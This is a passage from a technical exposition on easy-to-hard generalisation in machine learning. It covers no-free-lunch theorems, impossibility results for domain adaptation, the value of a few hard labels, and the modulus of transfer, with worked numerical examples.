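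The average of 1.5 gives all eight completions the same weight. Suppose instead that the answers can switch only once, from "no" to "yes", as in the threshold on a line, and that all five easy labels are "no". Four completions remain. Averaged over these four, a learner that answers "no, no, yes" makes 1 error, one that answers "no, no, no" makes 1.5, and one that answers "yes, no, no" makes 2.

### Wolpert's theorem

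The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert turned this kind of counting into a theorem about learning algorithms. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measures a learner by its off-training-set error, the error rate on problems that did not occur in training. If $d$ is the training set and $h_d$ the rule that the learner derives from it, this is

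$$E_{\text{off}}(d,f) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[h_d(x) \neq f(x) \;\big|\; x \notin d\big].$$

For yes-or-no answers, every learner's error on problems outside the training set averages exactly 1/2 over all possible true rules, weighted equally. This holds for any distribution of inputs and any training set that leaves some problems out, provided the choice of training problems carries no information about the answers to the others.

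So for any two algorithms, as many true rules favour one as favour the other, if we weight each win by its size. Wolpert's standard illustration compares cross-validation, which holds back parts of the labelled data and picks the candidate algorithm that makes the fewest errors on them, with anti-cross-validation, which picks the one that makes the most. Suppose the two candidates are "always no" and "always yes", and all five easy problems have the answer "no". Cross-validation then picks "always no", and anti-cross-validation picks "always yes". Of the eight completions, the four with at least two "no" answers favour cross-validation, and the other four favour anti-cross-validation.

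The equality depends on measuring performance by the number of errors. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that algorithms do differ under other losses, such as squared error. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, a learner that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every hard problem, while one that commits to 0 or 1 averages 0.5. Hedging therefore lowers squared error, but it does not help the learner identify which hard problems have the answer "yes".

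Wolpert also showed that low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together imply that the off-training-set error is probably low. An example from Ebtekar and colleagues makes this plausible. Let the problems and answers be the numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19 (keeping only the remainder after division by 19). In the training data, the problems 4, 8 and 11 have the answers 4, 8 and 11, respectively. The rules $x$ and $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ both fit these data, but for the problem 0 they predict 0 and 9. Each rule belongs to a class of only 361 rules, made by fixing the terms of degree two and higher and varying the coefficient of $x$ and the constant. The usual advice in learning theory to use a small class doesn't help choose between the rules, because the two classes are equally small and each contains a rule that fits the data.

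### Baxter's objection

Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, objected that the theorem was about the wrong situation. Off-training-set error excludes the training problems, so the distribution of test problems changes with each training set, whereas learning theory normally fixes the test distribution in advance. Suppose we fix it as $Q$ and still require that no test problem ever occurs in a training set. Any problem with positive probability under $P$ could occur in a training set, so $Q$ must give it probability zero. The supports of $P$ and $Q$ are therefore disjoint.

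Baxter concluded from this that the theorem has little relevance to machine learning. He compared such a situation to training a network to recognise faces by showing it handwritten characters, and pointed out that practitioners usually draw training and test data from the same distribution.

That arrangement may be impossible in a difficulty shift. Sums of five-digit and of six-digit numbers, for example, meet Baxter's condition exactly. Unlike his faces and characters, however, both kinds of sum follow the same rule, and it is reasonable to hope that a learner will find it. The theorem shows only that the five-digit sums do not imply that rule.

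The theorem's condition on how the training problems are chosen is less likely to hold. For example, a supervisor might label a number "composite" after finding a factor and leave it out of the training set if no factor turns up. A number's absence is then evidence that it is prime, and a learner that knows how the supervisor works can beat chance on the numbers left out. But that learner relies on an assumption about how the data arose.

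Overlap between the training and test distributions does not remove the need for an assumption about the true rule, although Baxter also concluded that some overlap is enough to escape the negative result without one. Suppose a learner must answer an arbitrary yes-or-no question about each of the 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and it has a million labelled pairs with $Q = P$, so overlap is complete. If every labelling is equally likely, the learner knows the answer for one pair in 8,100 and guesses on the rest, for an error of 49.99%. Overlap does allow the learner to test an assumption, by holding back labelled pairs and checking its predictions on them. When the supports are disjoint, held-back easy problems can't provide that check for the hard ones.

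### Does the uniform average describe the world?

A common reply to Wolpert is that true rules are not all equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that averaging uniformly over rules amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because yes and no are then equally likely answers to the next unseen problem, however many examples came before. Successful learning is good evidence against that assumption. If a model learns a yes-or-no question from examples and then answers a thousand new cases correctly, the probability of that result under the uniform average is $2^{-1000}$.

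Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, does not dispute this. He calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving theorems and says he does not advocate it. In his account, an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the actual distribution over rules. But knowing that this distribution is not uniform does not tell us which algorithm is aligned with it. He adds that if one algorithm does better than another under some distributions over rules, it does correspondingly worse under the others. He concludes that anyone who prefers an algorithm has to argue for a distribution that favours it.

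Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because averaging equally over distributions needs a justification just as averaging equally over rules did, and Wolpert has not given one. They also question whether it makes sense to speak of a probability distribution over all the learning problems in the world. They keep a weaker result that involves no average. For every algorithm that takes only data as its input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. In the eight-problem example, if the true answers are "yes, yes, yes", a learner that answers "no, no, no" gets everything wrong and a learner that always answers "yes" gets everything right.

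Their own proposal is to stop treating learning algorithms as functions of the data alone. Many standard algorithms take a second input, a model, which for a classifier is the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. The user chooses the class and with it the assumptions, and the algorithm can be justified relative to that choice. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule in $\mathcal{H}$ with the fewest training errors, is their main example. For a finite class and $n$ training examples drawn from the same distribution as the test problems, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

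$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|}{2n}},$$

which is about 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples. An algorithm that picks the rule with the most training errors converges to the worst rule in the class instead. When training covers only a small part of a large problem space, it can beat empirical risk minimisation only if every rule in the class is close to guessing, and then the class was useless anyway.

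This defence works against Wolpert's theorem when training and test problems come from one distribution, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the guarantee relies on that condition. It fails under a difficulty shift. Suppose the marble problems are all plain in training and all turned in use. A rule based on the comparing word alone then fits the easy data as well as the true rule does. Suppose also that the class contains these two rules and the reverse of the word rule. Empirical risk minimisation may pick the word rule and get every hard problem wrong. The algorithm that maximises training error picks the reversed rule, which is wrong on every easy problem and right on every hard one. The class contains the true rule, but when the problems get harder, a justification relative to a model also requires easy data that can eliminate the rules in the class that fail on hard problems.

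### Two candidate rules are enough

Restricting the class to plausible rules removes the wild completions that drive the counting argument, but the difficulty can survive with as few as two rules. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider numerical answers with noise. The learner knows that the true rule is either $f_1$ or $f_2$ and sees $n$ easy problems $x_i$ with answers $y_i = f(x_i) + \text{noise}$, where the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The two rules nearly agree on the easy problems. Their root-mean-square difference there is at most $\varepsilon$:

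$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[(f_1(x) - f_2(x))^2\big]} \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

A test is any procedure that looks at the sample and names one of the two rules. It has one probability of being right if $f_1$ is true and another if $f_2$ is true. Their Proposition 1 states that the smaller of these is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $u$.

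The proof treats the $n$ answers as a single point in $n$-dimensional space. If $f_1$ is true, the point scatters around the list of answers that $f_1$ gives, and if $f_2$ is true, around the list that $f_2$ gives. Let $S$ be the distance between the two lists. The best test picks the rule whose list is closer to the observed answers. It errs when noise moves the point more than half the distance towards the wrong list, so it is right with probability $\Phi(S/2\sigma)$. On average over training sets, $S^2$ is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. Because $\Phi(S/2\sigma)$ is an increasing, concave function of $S^2$, its average is at most $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/2\sigma)$. The smaller of the two success probabilities is never more than their average, so the same bound applies to it.

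For $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the lists are 0.1 apart. Half that distance is 0.05, or half a standard deviation of the noise, so the ceiling is $\Phi(0.5)$, about 69%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The table shows how the ceiling changes with the amount of data for $\sigma = 0.1$.

| Difference $\varepsilon$ on easy problems | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
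|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | 94% | above 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 52% | 56% | 69% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Cross-validation, training loss and error on held-back easy problems are all computed from the same sample, so the ceiling applies to each of them.

The formula does not depend on how far apart the rules are on hard problems. Aguilar and colleagues give the example of the sine function and a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by about 0.0016 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and by about 230 between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. With noise of 0.1, a learner would need roughly 42,000 examples from the inner range before the ceiling reached 95%. Both functions are smooth and have short formulas, so the usual remedies for the no-free-lunch theorems do not exclude either one.

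The result is also weaker than Wolpert's in another way. His average error stays at 1/2 for every sample size, while this ceiling rises towards 100% as $n$ grows well beyond $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is 100 in the worked example. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative in that range, where several of their own experiments lie. A learner can also overcome it completely if the candidates differ on easy problems and the learner can collect enough of them. The serious case for difficulty shifts is the bottom row of the table, where the candidates agree on every easy problem, as the true rule and the supervisor's rule for prime numbers do.

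### Labels from just beyond the boundary

Proposition 2 of the same paper concerns labelled problems from a narrow strip beyond the training range. Let the strip start at the boundary and have width $\delta$, let it contain $n_V$ labelled problems with the same noise, and let $D_V$ be the root-mean-square difference between the two rules on those problems. The best test that uses the strip is right with probability exactly

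$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_V}\,D_V}{2\sigma}\right).$$

This is the earlier formula with $D_V$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Boundary data help because $D_V$ can be much larger than $\varepsilon$. If the gap between the rules grows by at least $r$ per unit of distance past the boundary, and the problems are spread evenly over the strip, then $D_V$ is at least $r\delta/\sqrt{3}$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ as before, and the gap growing at a rate of $r = 1$, a strip of width 0.2 has $D_V \approx 0.115$. Ten labelled problems from this strip identify the right rule about 97% of the time, whereas the hundred easy problems could not guarantee more than 69%. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so one problem from the strip is as informative as about 130 easy ones.

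Aguilar and colleagues tried this as a way of choosing among four descriptions of the input when the true function is a sine curve. Cross-validation inside the training range chose the right one in 244 of 300 trials, and validation on a strip just outside it did so in all 300. The task favours the strip, because the polynomial alternatives leave the sine curve soon after the boundary. (The networks that they trained on such descriptions belong to a later section.)

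A strip does not help if the candidate rules disagree only on problems beyond it. In the threshold example where all the easy answers are 0, labels for problems up to 1.2 cannot distinguish a threshold of 1.5 from one of 1.9, because both rules give 0 for all of those problems. The prime number example is more favourable because the supervisor's rule already fails at 121, the first number beyond the easy range, so one correct label there would show that the rule is wrong. But the supervisor would label 121 "prime". The strip's labels must be better than the supervisor's, so somebody must be able to solve problems slightly harder than the easy ones. If such people exist, their time is better spent labelling the hardest problems they can answer reliably than labelling more easy ones.

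### Success without a guarantee

A learner that prefers rules with a single switch gets every hard problem right when the true threshold is 0.5, whether or not anyone has justified the preference. No-free-lunch theorems don't contradict this, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Wolpert's 1996 disclaimer that he was not claiming all algorithms to be equivalent in practice. The theorems do rule out a proof of success that starts from the easy labels alone. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert wrote that anyone who fits a rule to a training set and uses it in the real world is implicitly assuming something about the physical universe.

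Past success does not remove the need for such an assumption. Suppose training on easy problems has worked in ten subjects, and developers want to infer that it will work in an eleventh. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument also applies here, with each subject treated as one problem and its complete rule as the answer. Even after ten rules are fully revealed, every possible rule for the eleventh subject is still consistent with the record, and each occurs equally often among the remaining possibilities. The record is evidence only if the subjects resemble one another. That is a reasonable assumption if all eleven are school sciences. But the record can only include subjects where someone could grade the hard answers, and the eleventh may matter precisely because no one can grade its hard answers.

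Ebtekar and colleagues propose starting with a preference for rules that a short computer program can produce from the information we already have. Whatever assumption we start with must exclude some of the completions that fit the easy labels, and anyone who promises good answers to the hard problems must justify excluding them.

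## How much do unlabelled hard problems, or a few labelled ones, help?

Hard problems are often easy to collect but difficult to label. A mathematician, for example, can list many open questions without being able to answer any of them. Since easy labels leave many candidate answers open, could a large set of unlabelled hard problems rule some of them out? Reweighting and the divergence bounds already use unlabelled hard problems, but only to choose weights or measure the shift.

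### Three assumptions and two failures

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner that receives labelled problems from $P$ and unlabelled problems from $Q$. They consider three assumptions:

- easy and hard inputs are similar, in the sense of a small HΔH-divergence;
- one rule in the class does well on both, so the joint error $\lambda$ is small;
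- the shift is a covariate shift.

By the divergence bound, similar inputs and a small $\lambda$ are together enough for adaptation to succeed. The paper proves that if covariate shift replaces either condition, adaptation can fail, whatever algorithm the learner uses and however many problems it sees.

A difficulty shift usually looks like covariate shift with a small $\lambda$. The true rule stays the same and the class contains a rule that is good everywhere, but the hard inputs are far from the easy ones. An example with thresholds on a line proves that this case cannot be solved in general. Let $P$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and $Q$ uniform on $(1,2]$, and let every easy answer be 0. In world A the true threshold is 1, so every hard answer is 1. In world B it is 2, so every hard answer is 0. The true rule belongs to the class in both worlds, so $\lambda = 0$.

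The learner draws labelled easy problems and unlabelled hard ones, then chooses a rule. Wherever that rule answers 0 on a hard problem it is wrong in world A, and wherever it answers 1 it is wrong in world B. Its hard errors in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Because the samples have the same distribution in both worlds, the probability that the hard error is at least 1/2 in world A and the probability that it is at least 1/2 in world B add up to at least 1. So in at least one of the worlds, the learner's hard error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This holds for any number of unlabelled hard problems, because the learner can find out from them only that hard problems are spread evenly between 1 and 2, which is true in both worlds.

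In the proof for covariate shift with similar inputs, easy and hard problems alternate. Suppose the odd numbers from 1 to 20,000 are the easy problems, all with the answer 0, and the even numbers are the hard ones. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost the same fraction of the odd numbers as of the even numbers, so half the divergence is 0.0001. But the answers to the even numbers could be all 0 or all 1, and again the learner sees nothing that distinguishes these cases. If they are all 1, $\lambda$ is 0.9999.

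The theorems show that for every learner, there is a true rule that satisfies the assumptions but on which the learner fails. A particular difficulty shift may still be easier to handle, as it is with a threshold of 0.5.

The argument doesn't need disjoint supports either. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that giving each missing problem a tiny probability doesn't change the outcome. If $P$ put a total probability of one in a billion on the range from 1 to 2, the density ratio would be finite, but a million labelled problems drawn from $P$ would still include none from that range 99.9% of the time.

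Worst cases can seem too pessimistic, so *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) considers the average case instead. It proves that any learner's error is at least a measure of the uncertainty about the hard labels, given everything the learner has seen. Suppose we think all thresholds from 0 to 2 are equally likely, and every easy answer turns out to be 0. The threshold is then equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2. The learner's best guess is 1.5, which gives an average hard error of 25%. Seeing more unlabelled hard questions does not change that figure.

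### Reweighting that helps in one world and harms in the other

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also show that unlabelled hard problems can make a learner worse. Let the easy problems be uniform on $[0,1]$, with the answer 0 up to 0.7, 1 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 0 above 0.9. The hard problems are uniform on $[0.9,1]$, and the learner must choose a threshold above which it answers 1. Ordinary training picks 0.7, which errs only on the last tenth of the easy problems. Reweighting towards the hard problems puts nearly all the weight on that last tenth, where the easy answers are all 0, so it picks a threshold of 1. If the hard answers are all 1, this threshold gets every hard problem wrong, while 0.7 gets every one right.

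| True answers to the hard problems | $\lambda$ | Hard error, ordinary training | Hard error, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 0 | 0.2 | 100% | 0% |
| all 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 100% |

The learner's data are identical in the two rows. Both rows can be covariate shifts, even though easy and hard problems above 0.9 have opposite answers in the second row. We can place the problems on a fine grid, with the easy ones above 0.9 only on odd points and the hard ones only on even points, so that no problem occurs in both sets. The exact density ratio would then be infinite, but methods that match the two samples on intervals, such as the discrepancy minimisation of Mansour and colleagues, still shift the weight to the problems above 0.9.

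In practice, reweighting towards hard problems means giving more weight to the hardest of the easy ones. This is a good idea if the hard problems behave like those, but we can't tell whether they do from the questions alone.

### How many problems does good overlap require?

In these constructions the learner never has a relevant label. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume much more and still get a discouraging answer. No problem is more than twice as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, the true rule is the same, and the learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a rule with no hard error. Even so, the number of problems it needs grows without limit as the set $X$ of possible problems grows. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of slides, gives the exact statement. To reach a hard error of at most $\varepsilon$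 with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner needs at least

$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

problems, counting labelled easy ones and unlabelled hard ones together, whenever $\varepsilon + \delta < 1/2$. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and the 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, that is about 70,000. For questions of thirty words from a vocabulary of a thousand, $|X|$ is $10^{90}$ and the requirement is about $8 \times 10^{44}$.

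A simple case that meets the assumptions shows where a square root can come from. Suppose the 8.1 billion pairs are split arbitrarily into two halves, and the answer is "yes" on one half and "no" on the other. $P$ is uniform over all the pairs, and $Q$ is uniform over one of the halves. The class contains only "always yes" and "always no", so the learner has to work out which of the two is perfect on the hard problems. If none of its unlabelled hard problems also occurs among its labelled easy problems, it has almost no information about which rule is right. A single match is enough to identify the rule. With $s$ labelled easy problems and $t$ unlabelled hard ones, the expected number of matches is $st/|X|$, which reaches 1 when $s$ and $t$ are both 90,000, the square root of $|X|$.

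The expected number of matches also reaches 1 with 1,000 labels and 8.1 million unlabelled questions. Ben-David and Urner prove, for some settings, that most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled hard problems, with only as many labels as ordinary learning theory requires for the class. Without any hard questions, the learner in the example could only memorise the answers to most of the pairs, which would take billions of labels. So unlabelled hard problems can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but only because the two distributions overlap and a simple rule is known to fit the hard ones. If the supports are disjoint, no matches can occur.

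### Near matches

Exact matches matter so much because a label for one problem implies nothing about any other. If similar problems usually have the same answer, a near match will do. Ben-David, Urner and Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Domain adaptation—can quantity compensate for quality?*, formalise this with a condition called probabilistic Lipschitzness. For every slope $L$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[\text{some } x' \text{ has } |f(x) - f(x')| > L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert\big] \;\le\; \phi(L).$$

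For yes-or-no answers, the event inside the brackets is that some problem with the opposite answer lies closer than $1/L$ to the given one. The function $\phi$ limits how many problems lie that close to a boundary between answers, so the condition is mild if few problems occur near the boundaries.

The learner then needs only the simplest of methods, which is to give each hard problem the answer of the nearest easy one. Suppose problems have $d$ features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the correct answers are free of noise, and every box of problems has at least $C$ times as much probability under $P$ as under $Q$. With $m$ easy labels, the expected hard error is at most

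$$\phi(L) + \frac{4L\sqrt{d}}{C}\, m^{-1/(d+1)}$$

for every choice of $L$. Take one feature, $C = 1/2$ and a million easy labels. If hard problems are spread evenly across the point where the answer switches, then $\phi(L) = 2/L$, and the best choice of $L$ gives a bound of 25%. If no problems occur in a gap of width 0.2 around the switch, then $\phi(5) = 0$ and the bound is 4%.

The bound depends heavily on the number of features. With twenty, halving the last term takes about two million times as much data. If some box contains hard problems and no easy ones, $C$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Under this bound, more data can therefore make up for less suitable data only within the region that the easy problems cover.

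This method uses no hard problems in training. However, the same paper proves that a learner needs them when it must output a rule from a fixed class, for example because users need the rule to be fast or readable. The earlier example of fitting a straight line to $x^2$ shows why. The best line is $0.5x - 0.04$ for problems between 0 and 0.5, and $1.5x - 0.54$ for problems between 0.5 and 1. Even if the easy data determine the curve exactly, the learner must know where the hard problems are to choose the best line for them.

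### When questions carry information about answers

Whether hard questions contain any information about their answers also depends on the direction of causation. Ha and Chen (2025) point out in *When few labeled target data suffice* that if the input causes the label, unlabelled target data reveal how the inputs are distributed but nothing about how the label depends on the input. If the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, the inputs can reveal the labels.

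Suppose a test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Half the patients in an easy population are sick, but the share $s$ in a hard population is unknown. If 26% of tests in the hard population are positive, then $0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.26$, so 20% of its patients are sick. A positive test there means a 69% chance of disease, compared with 90% in the easy population. This calculation requires no diagnoses from the hard population, but it assumes that the test has the same error rates in both populations, as it would under prior probability shift.

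Most of the problems in this subject are of the other kind. Whether 143 is prime follows from the number, and a list of a million larger numbers shows nothing about which of them are prime. (Unlabelled hard problems can still help a learner decide when to decline to answer, which a later section discusses.)

### Mixing a few hard labels with many easy ones

Sometimes people can label a few hard problems correctly at great expense. Ben-David and colleagues, in the 2010 paper that contains the divergence bound, analyse a learner that minimises a weighted mix of its error rates on the two samples,

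$$\alpha\,\hat R_Q(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat R_P(h),$$

where the hats mark error rates on the training data. A weight of $\alpha = 1$ uses only the hard labels and $\alpha = 0$ only the easy ones. Let $n_P$ and $n_Q$ be the numbers of easy and hard labels, $v$ the VC dimension of the class, and $A$ the sum of half the divergence, its sampling error and $\lambda$. Leaving out logarithms and constants inside the square root, their bound on how far the learner's hard error exceeds that of the best rule in the class is

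$$2\sqrt{v}\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{n_Q} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n_P}} \;+\; 2(1-\alpha)A.$$

The square root measures noise, which is smallest when every example counts equally. The last term measures bias, which disappears when the learner ignores the easy data. Minimising the sum gives the best weight. It is 1 if $n_Q \ge v/A^2$, and otherwise

$$\alpha^* = \frac{n_Q}{n_P+n_Q}\left(1 + \frac{n_P}{\sqrt{(v/A^2)(n_P+n_Q) - n_P n_Q}}\right).$$

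Suppose $v = 100$ and there are 10,000 easy labels. The table gives the best weight for two cases: $A = 1$, which is the value when the supports are disjoint and a common rule is perfect, and $A = 0.2$, which represents a mild shift.

| Hard labels | Weight if every example counts equally | Best weight, $A = 1$ | Best weight, $A = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
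| 90 | 0.9% | 28% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 100% | 31% |
| 2,500 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

With 50 hard labels and $A = 1$, the best weighting counts each hard label about 16 times as much as an easy one. With 100 or more hard labels, the learner should discard the easy data, and even a billion more easy labels would not change that, because the bias they add is larger than the noise they remove.

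Once we restore the logarithms and constants, the bound is above 1 everywhere in the table, so these weights are at best a rough guide. Ben-David and colleagues tested the shape of the bound instead of its value. They trained classifiers to separate favourable from unfavourable Amazon product reviews, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware as the source. The weight that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave a low test error, and it rose with the number of clothing reviews. With their 1,600 features and an estimated $A$ of about 0.72, minimising the bound means dropping the source data at around 3,130 target labels. They ignored $\lambda$, which is reasonable for reviews because people praise books and shirts in much the same words. For hard problems, assuming that $\lambda$ is negligible would be a guess, and estimating it takes enough hard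 labels to make the easy data unnecessary.

The advice can fail badly in the threshold example, where $v = 1$ and $A = 1$, so the formula discards every easy label once there is a single hard one. If the true threshold is 0.5, the easy data would have given a perfect score on the hard problems. But the single hard label might be a 1 at 1.4, which is consistent with every threshold below 1.4.

### What a hard label is worth

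Hanneke and Kpotufe (2019), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, replace the divergence by a measure of how quickly the hard error falls as the easy error does. Suppose one rule $h^*$ in the class is the best for both easy and hard problems. The pair $P$, $Q$ has transfer exponent $\rho$ if, for some constant $C$ and every rule $h$ in the class,

$$\big(R_Q(h) - R_Q(h^*)\big)^{\rho} \;\le\; C\,\big(R_P(h) - R_P(h^*)\big).$$

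This exponent depends on the class and the true rule, unlike the $\gamma$ of Kpotufe and Martinet, which compares only the inputs. If the labels have no noise, the best hard error that a learner can guarantee is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{v}{n_P}\right)^{1/\rho},\; \frac{v}{n_Q}\right\}.$$

The learner does about as well as it would with only the more informative of its two samples. For small $v$, $n_P$ easy labels are worth about $n_P^{1/\rho}$ hard ones, so 10,000 easy labels are worth about 100 hard ones when $\rho = 2$ and 10 when $\rho = 4$.

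An exponent of 2 arises naturally when the hard problems are borderline cases. Suppose the correct answer changes at 0.5, the hard problems are uniform on $[0,1]$, and the easy problems have density proportional to their distance from 0.5. A rule whose threshold is off by $s$ then has error $s$ on the hard problems but only $2s^2$ on the easy ones. Either 10,000 labelled easy problems or 100 labelled hard ones are enough to locate the threshold to within about 0.01.

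Unlike the divergence, the exponent also distinguishes the two cases in the original threshold example. When the true threshold is 0.5, every rule with a positive hard error is wrong on half of the easy problems, so the inequality holds for every positive $\rho$ and hard labels add nothing. When the threshold is 1.5, the rule with threshold 2 has no easy error and a hard error of 0.5, so no finite $\rho$ works and only hard labels help. Ten random hard labels bring the average hard error down to about 5%. If the learner can choose which problems an expert labels, it can halve the range of possible thresholds with each label, and five labels then guarantee a hard error below 1.6%. This requires a hard problem near each halfway point, which a large unlabelled set can help supply.

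Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a learner need not know $\rho$ in advance. It can keep every rule that the hard labels do not clearly contradict, then choose the one among them that fits the easy labels best. This protects it against negative transfer, where easy data increase the error on hard problems. *Help Me Help You* (2024) mentions an alternative by Klivans and colleagues, who test the easy data against unlabelled hard problems and reject the easy data if they would lead to a large error. These tests use no hard labels, but they sometimes reject easy data that would be useful.

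The value of easy data also depends on the class of rules, as Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) emphasise. A richer class makes each hard label more important. For example, if we let the rules switch twice, the world with a threshold of 0.5 loses its finite exponent, because a rule that switches back at 1.5 fits every easy label.

A few labelled hard problems can be enough, even when the problems are complicated, if the shift is simple. For linear models in which the label causes the inputs, Ha and Chen prove that the number of labels needed grows with the number of dimensions in which the domains differ, not with the number of features. They also note that a few labels are generally not enough when the shift can be arbitrary. The marble problems are a favourable case. A learner trained only on plain problems may be unsure whether to follow the comparing word or reverse the operation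 when a problem is turned, and one correctly labelled turned problem is enough to settle this. A label from a supervisor who wrongly follows the comparing word would make the learner more confident in that rule.

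## Which assumptions let easy data settle the answers to hard problems?

Easy labels settle the answers to hard problems if all the rules that fit those labels nearly agree on the hard problems. This requires that any two rules in the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ that nearly agree on easy problems also nearly agree on hard ones, a condition on $P$, $Q$ and $\mathcal{H}$ together. This condition can hold even when the supports of $P$ and $Q$ are disjoint, so it can replace the assumption that they overlap.

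### The modulus of transfer

The modulus of transfer is the largest disagreement on hard problems between two rules that disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the easy ones:

$$\omega(\varepsilon) = \sup\big\{ D_Q(h,h') \;:\; h,h' \in \mathcal{H},\; D_P(h,h') \le \varepsilon \big\}.$$

Suppose the true rule $f$ belongs to the class and the learner finds a rule $h$ from the class with easy error at most $\varepsilon$. Then $h$ and $f$ disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the easy problems, so $R_Q(h) \le \omega(\varepsilon)$. If $\omega(\varepsilon)$ shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$, enough easy data guarantees a small hard error. Conversely, if two rules agree on every easy problem but disagree on a share $w$ of the hard ones, then by the two-world argument from the impossibility theorems, every learner has a hard error of at least $w/2$ in one of the worlds.

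A bounded density ratio meets the condition for every class, because if no problem is more than $b$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then $\omega(\varepsilon) \le b\varepsilon$. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a version for partial coverage, in which the excess error (error above the unavoidable minimum) on hard problems is at most a multiple of the excess error on easy problems, plus the share of hard problems that the easy data cover poorly. As with reweighting, that share is added in full unless the class itself links answers on hard problems to answers on easy ones.

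Hanneke and Kpotufe define a close relative in *Help Me Help You*, the weak modulus of transfer:

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \sup\big\{ \mathcal{E}_Q(h) \;:\; h \in \mathcal{H},\; \mathcal{E}_P(h) \le \varepsilon \big\},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_P(h)$ and $\mathcal{E}_Q(h)$ are the amounts by which the errors of $h$ exceed the lowest in the class. If $f$ belongs to the class, these are simply the errors of $h$, so $\delta$ is $\omega$ with one of the two rules held at $f$. The pairwise modulus is therefore what a learner can promise before it sees any labels, and the weak modulus describes one particular world.

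In the threshold example, if the true threshold is 0.5, then $\delta(\varepsilon) = 0$ for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, since only rules that get half of the easy problems wrong make errors on hard ones. If the true threshold is 1.5, the rules with thresholds 1 and 2 keep $\delta(\varepsilon)$ at 0.5 however small $\varepsilon$ is. Hanneke and Kpotufe call the limit of $\delta(\varepsilon)$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero the upper pivot. It is the part of the hard error that no amount of easy data can remove, which is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

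Half the HΔH-divergence is 1 in both worlds, so it can't distinguish them. Neither can the pairwise modulus over the whole class, since the rules with thresholds 1 and 2 agree on every easy problem. But once the learner has the easy answers, it can discard the rules that fit them badly and find the largest disagreement among the rest on hard problems, without needing the hard answers. If the easy answers switch between 0.48 and 0.53, the largest remaining disagreement is 0, and if they are all 0, it is 1. A learner that knows the right class can therefore tell the favourable world from the unfavourable one.

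Hanneke and Kpotufe also define a strong modulus for learners with some hard labels, which considers only rules that do fairly well on hard problems. Suppose every rule switches from 0 to 1 at some point between 0 and 1, and some rules switch back to 0 at 1.5. Suppose also that the true rule switches to 1 at 0.5 and never switches back, and that $Q$ is uniform on $[0,2]$. Many easy labels might locate the first switch to within 0.001, but they leave open the rules that switch back, which err on a quarter of the hard problems. A few hard labels alone might limit the hard error to 10%, which excludes every rule that switches back. Combined with the easy labels, they limit the hard error to 0.05%. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that no such gap between the moduli arises when both the class and the loss are convex, as in linear regression.

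### Linear rules

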